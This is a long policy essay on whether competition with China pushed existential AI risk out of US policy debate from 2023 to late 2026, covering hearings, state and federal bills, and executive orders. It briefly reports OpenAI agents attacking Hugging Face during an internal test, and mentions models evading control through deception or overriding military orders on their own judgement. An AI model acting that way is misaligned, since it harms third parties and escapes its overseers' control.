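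Better technology could help verify a deal. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that the government speed up the development of verification tools for parties that distrust each other, and also extend the American lead to gain time and leverage. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Amodei supports, began in 2025 as a proposal to make exported chips report their location, and a treaty could use the same feature. But in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Beijing would be unlikely to welcome a tracking device that the United States designed for export controls unless Chinese engineers could inspect it and American chips carried it too.

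### Would Beijing keep its word?

Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty with China was fanciful. Nuclear arms control could tolerate some cheating because each side kept thousands of warheads, and a few more made little difference. If AI speeds up AI research, a country that broke an AI treaty for a few months might gain a decisive advantage, so the temptation to cheat would be much greater. Sceptics can also cite the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi not to hack companies for commercial gain. Three years later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was violating it.

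The timing of a cap strengthens their case. A cap at today's frontier would stop American companies at once, while Chinese companies could keep advancing until they reached it. Beijing's compliance would not be tested until the American lead had gone, because it would not have to restrain its companies before then. The United States would therefore need working verification before Chinese developers caught up, and they could catch up in less than a year.

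The sceptics are less convincing when they treat Chinese restraint as impossible. The party has its own reasons to fear a technology that escapes control, and its licensing system for chatbots shows that it can make companies wait. thezvi reported in November that Dan Wang, an analyst of China's technology industry, expects Beijing to clamp down on AI. Other countries don't need to trust a state that limits AI for its own reasons in the same way as one that makes a concession. In RAND's game, two leaders could stay cautious if both thought the shared danger was large enough, but neither Trump nor Xi has said publicly that he thinks so.

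Lifland wants the United States to test Beijing's intentions by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate a deal. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and the party seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The plan allows for the possibility that the sceptics are right about China, and limits the damage if they are. A three-month pause would use up about half the measured lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed, and less if they depend on American models as heavily as the evidence on distillation suggests. The plan would need a president willing to take that risk and American companies willing to stop at the same time.

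## Did the China argument push existential risk out of the US policy debate?

Lifland's plan needs a president who believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2023 the White House, senators of both parties and the heads of leading AI companies all discussed that danger in public. Two years later the president, the vice president and the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee talked mostly about beating China. Critics of the race tend to conclude that competition with China displaced existential risk as a subject. Abiri, for example, writes that a competitive framework has overtaken AI policy discussions since 2022. That is true of Washington only if existential risk was once prominent in the debate there and the China argument is the reason it lost that prominence.

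### 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw the licence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of six of the subcommittee's hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes his fear that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs.

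Two weeks later Altman, Dario Amodei and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. In October President Biden ordered companies training models above 10^26 operations to report their safety tests to the government. Under his order, a model counted as dangerous if, among other things, it could evade human control through deception. A few days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries including the United States and China agreed that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Biden administration used the occasion to announce a US AI Safety Institute to test such models.

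In December the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a forum on "Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios". Hannas and Chang (2023), two former CIA employees who monitor Chinese AI at Georgetown University, were among those who submitted statements. Senators evidently saw no conflict between discussing China and existential risk.

Existential risk was prominent in 2023, but it competed for attention with concerns about China and the US lead in AI. The House had created its select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that January, four months before Altman testified (Kuntz 2024, *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*). Leach found that one of three beliefs running through the hearings was what she calls "AI nationalism", the idea that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asked senators to weigh national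 security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would strengthen the Communist Party's values. The head of a deepfake detection company warned against copying China's regulations.

Many people also thought AI's present harms deserved more attention. During the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm faces an existential threat. Leach similarly argues that speculation at the hearings about what AI might one day do led senators to neglect surveillance, discrimination and environmental damage.

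Congress also did not seriously consider stopping or slowing AI development. That March, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Blumenthal believed that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He thought commercial pressure would prevent it, because companies were in a gold rush with few rules to restrain them. The China argument could therefore have displaced only proposals for licences, reporting and testing.

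### The fight over SB 1047

California made the first serious attempt to turn the warnings into binding law. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties, write a safety plan, and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe.

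The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would drive engineers out of California and that frontier rules were a federal matter, partly because of national security. Other opponents worried about open-weight models, whose developers can't shut down copies they no longer control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Thierer pointed out in his *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, a May 2025 statement for the free-market R Street Institute, that many Democrats in Congress had written letters before the veto. Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because a small model might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not cite China as a reason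 for the veto.

SB 1047 is weak evidence that the China argument pushed existential risk out of the debate. The most closely watched AI bill in the country was about catastrophic risk, and it failed mostly on arguments about innovation, open models and poor design.

In 2024 Washington was moving towards racing China on AI but had not dropped safety. A bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press report. In October Biden signed a national security memorandum that told agencies to keep the country ahead in AI and gave the AI Safety Institute a central role in testing frontier models. A month later the congressional commission urged a race to AGI with its proposed Manhattan Project, but did not call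 for relaxing any safety rule.

### 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Companies no longer had to report their safety tests, and the government did not replace that requirement.

Three weeks later, in Paris, Vance told a summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The summit was the successor to Bletchley, and France, the host, had already replaced "safety" in its title with "action". The change showed that interest in the worst risks was fading outside Washington too, as governments competed for investment. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement.

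Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, two years after his first testimony, for Ted Cruz's hearing "Winning the AI Race". He had previously asked for a licensing agency, but now he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down". The change has at least two possible explanations. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead of everyone, and a licensing system might have protected it from smaller rivals. By 2025 it had strong competitors at home and in China, so a licence would have been a burden. Altman may also have sincerely concluded that Chinese progress had made delay more dangerous. In its submission to the White House two months earlier, OpenAI had made that argument while still warning of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

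In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had too often been presented as national security. The department also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems, and its best-known publications since then have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). Neither new name includes the word "safety". But the centre's work has changed less than its name, since it still tests how well models can hack and how easily users can defeat their safeguards.

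Existential risk still came up in some unlikely places. That June, Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, used the language of the race to explain it to the House China committee. "We're not in one AI race with China – we're in two," he said. The first was the familiar contest for economic and military advantage, and the second was a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation".

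Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also testified. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, praises much of what he said but criticizes him for repeatedly backing away from the gravest risks and stressing lesser concerns. If that is fair, some of the silence about those risks in 2025 came from people who feared them but had decided that Washington would not listen. That December, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), addressed a Senate subcommittee in remarks titled "Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership".

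The China argument also lost its biggest legislative test in the year it had the most influence. Its advocates had warned that America would lose the race without a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip the ban from the budget bill. Many senators were thinking of children, artists and the rights of their states, and the vote had little to do with extinction.

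### Has anyone counted?

There does not appear to be a published count of how often members of Congress or their bills mention China and how often they mention extinction or loss of control. Leach sorted statements into themes but did not report how often each theme appeared, and the hearings she studied end in 2024. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collected statements by leaders in both countries, but the search was for people who acknowledged extreme risks and was not meant to be systematic, so it can't show whether such statements became less common.

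The count would be feasible with *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset that breaks congressional hearings into questions and answers and records who spoke. A researcher could search its AI hearings for each set of terms, year by year, but would still need some judgement. Harris used "existential" to describe a lost insurance policy, and a senator can describe human extinction without the word. Josh Hawley did so in 2023 when he asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

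The titles of hearings and forums offer a rough substitute. The ones below are examples, and a full list might look less tidy.

| Date | Body | Title |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Rules for Artificial Intelligence |
| July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Principles for Regulation |
| December 2023 | Senate forum | Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios |
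| May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Winning the AI Race |
| May 2025 | House hearing | AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership |
| December 2025 | Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee | Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership |

An account from the R Street Institute is consistent with this. Its witness testified at three House hearings on AI within three months in 2025, on competition with China, federal and state regulation, and the government's own use of AI. None was about catastrophic risk. But the party that holds the chair chooses the hearing titles, and Democrats held the Senate in 2023 while Republicans held both chambers in 2025. The pattern in the table may be due to elections as much as to China.

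### Other causes

DeepSeek's success is the most popular alternative explanation, but it came too late to cause the first and biggest change, the repeal of Biden's order. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. R1 later gave David Sacks and OpenAI fresh evidence that the American lead was narrow.

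The 2024 election explains more of the change than the China argument does. It made Sacks the president's adviser and Cruz a committee chairman, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its reporting rule, within hours of taking office. The Biden administration had tried to stay ahead of China while testing models for catastrophic dangers, so competing with China did not require giving up the tests. If Harris had won, the order would probably have survived the release of DeepSeek's R1, although Congress might have been no more willing to legislate.

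Industry money had part of its influence through that election. Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, and Biden's AI policy was one of their complaints. Leading the Future, the political committee that their firm and OpenAI's president back, started only in August 2025. It may have discouraged later bills, but it can't have caused a change that was complete by that spring.

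Disbelief in existential risk also mattered. Trump and Sacks have both treated the fear as a political fabrication, and by 2025 sceptics could point out that the disasters people warned of in 2023 had not happened. For them, the China argument was only an extra reason to oppose safety rules.

The China argument had more influence over people who took the danger seriously than over those who didn't. It explains why someone like Altman could keep warning about AI but stop asking for licensing, and why Anthropic's witnesses spent so much of their time on chips and China. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders had given the 2023 debate much of its authority, and when they changed the subject, lawmakers heard fewer warnings from the people building the technology.

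### The subject returns

The administration was still fighting frontier safety laws early in 2026. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won almost 70% of the vote.

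By April members of Congress were raising worst-case AI risks again. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable that "took a turn toward the existential". The members' concerns varied. One Republican asked about AI-generated pornography, and another feared that a model might reach its own moral conclusions and refuse to let American forces kill.

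In May the China argument delayed even a voluntary measure. Trump postponed his order on sharing models with the government before release, telling reporters that America was ahead of China and that he wouldn't do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a version of it less than two weeks later, according to an article on the site of Senator Banks's office (2026). Hacking had made the danger from AI hard to separate from the race with China. In the same article, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that even a six-day lead over China mattered, because Americans could use a model that finds software flaws to fix their own systems first.

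In July OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, and loss of control became a news story.

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that by 10 September a bipartisan group of senators was expected to introduce a safety bill within a week. Two days later Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk backed greater caution. Harris went further and asked for a slowdown, a federal oversight body and an international agreement that included China, according to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*.

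Trump answered on 14 September that fears of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" were a "HOAX", according to an Axios report relayed by Corky (2026) in *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*. He also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", said that America was leading China and would continue to, and named himself as the only guardrail AI needed. EURweb also reports him as saying that slowing down could surrender an advantage to China and that the government already had substantial power to act against AI companies.

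These are separate arguments with different implications. If the danger is a hoax, the state of the race with China is irrelevant to whether America needs safety rules. If Washington already has the power to restrain companies, the president accepts that it may sometimes have to use that power, as it did against Anthropic that June.

Amodei had said that some agreements between companies would need government support, because competitors that jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks answered the companies' request for help by saying they did not need Washington's permission to slow down. That is true of any one company acting alone, but companies that agreed to slow down together would have to take the legal risk themselves.

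On 29 September Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump had called the fear of superintelligence a hoax two weeks earlier, but by signing a document about controlling it, he conceded that the companies needed some kind of check. He also kept the power to impose one away from Congress.

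### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Lau and colleagues report that the party will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

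The election results don't show that voters were worried about extinction. According to WilmerHale, candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Some of the winners do care about existential risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and California's current frontier law, won a seat in the House. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, ran on a plan for an AI safety agency that could block releases and order shutdowns, and said he wanted at least a pause in frontier development.

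Several Republicans have also shifted. Cruz, who spent 2025 warning that European-style rules would lose the race, said in November that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. WFTV, which reported the remark, says he opposes a Democratic proposal to move the subject from his committee and others to a new one.

### Federal bills in December 2026

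Cruz had spent much of the autumn negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. Their draft would put a "duty of care" on AI developers. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of models it considered unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. In exchange, the law would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

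Like Anthropic's earlier plan, this would mainly delay models that the government had a reason to stop, so it is milder than the pre-release approval Sacks opposes.

The talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said the parties had not agreed on the text and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Overriding state laws looks like one obstacle, since Maria Cantwell, who is likely to take over Cruz's committee, opposes doing so through a comprehensive federal law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

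| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune | Set a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, override state laws | Not introduced when talks stalled in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require safety plans and audits | Trahan is rewriting it to spare stricter state laws and cover AI that builds AI. Obernolte has not signed on |
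| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In committee |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Obernolte (R), Lieu (D) | Combine more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for whistleblowers | Introduced in April |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill that most directly addresses the fear of losing control of AI. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, using an unreleased model, so the bill would not have applied to the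 attack that prompted it.

If Congress doesn't pass a bill by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the new Senate, Democrats will need four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually needed to end debate. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Freedom Bunker reports that Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, still thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, because Democrats could attach it to a bill that the government can't do without.

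Supporters of rules now try to answer the China argument in advance. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Schumer's spokeswoman promised laws on "serious risks" that would keep the country at the forefront of innovation. At a House hearing in June, both parties had agreed on the need to stay ahead of China (Quaggin 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). They disagree about whether safety rules endanger the US lead.

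Opponents have been changing their case too. On a podcast released on 7 November, Sacks predicted that Democrats would create a federal department to approve frontier models and use it to suppress "dissonant thought". He said the result would be a surveillance and censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence". He does not mention China in the remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes. The omission suggests that his opposition to approval never depended on the race with China, though censorship may simply be a better argument for a conservative audience after Democrats won an election.

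### Where "displaced" fits

The China argument pushed existential risk out of White House policy from January 2025 to about May 2026. In that time the administration dropped the reporting rule, took "safety" out of the AI Safety Institute's name, fought state laws on frontier models and left catastrophic risk out of its plans for a national law. The claim is only loosely true of Congress, which had passed nothing on the subject that could be pushed aside, and whose own China committee held a hearing on superintelligence. It isn't true of the states, since California and New York both adopted frontier safety laws in the same period.

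The claim that the China argument pushed existential risk out of the US policy debate is wrong for 2023 and 2024, when talk of China and talk of catastrophe grew together. Abiri dates the shift to 2022, which is at least two years too early for Washington. The claim has been out of date in Congress and among the companies since the summer of 2026, though Trump still rejects the danger outright.

The 2024 election explains more of what happened in 2025 than the China argument does. Trump's officials would probably have removed Biden's rules even if China had been years behind. The argument had more effect on what AI companies asked for, and that deprived supporters of safety rules of their most persuasive witnesses until the accidents of 2026 brought some of them back.
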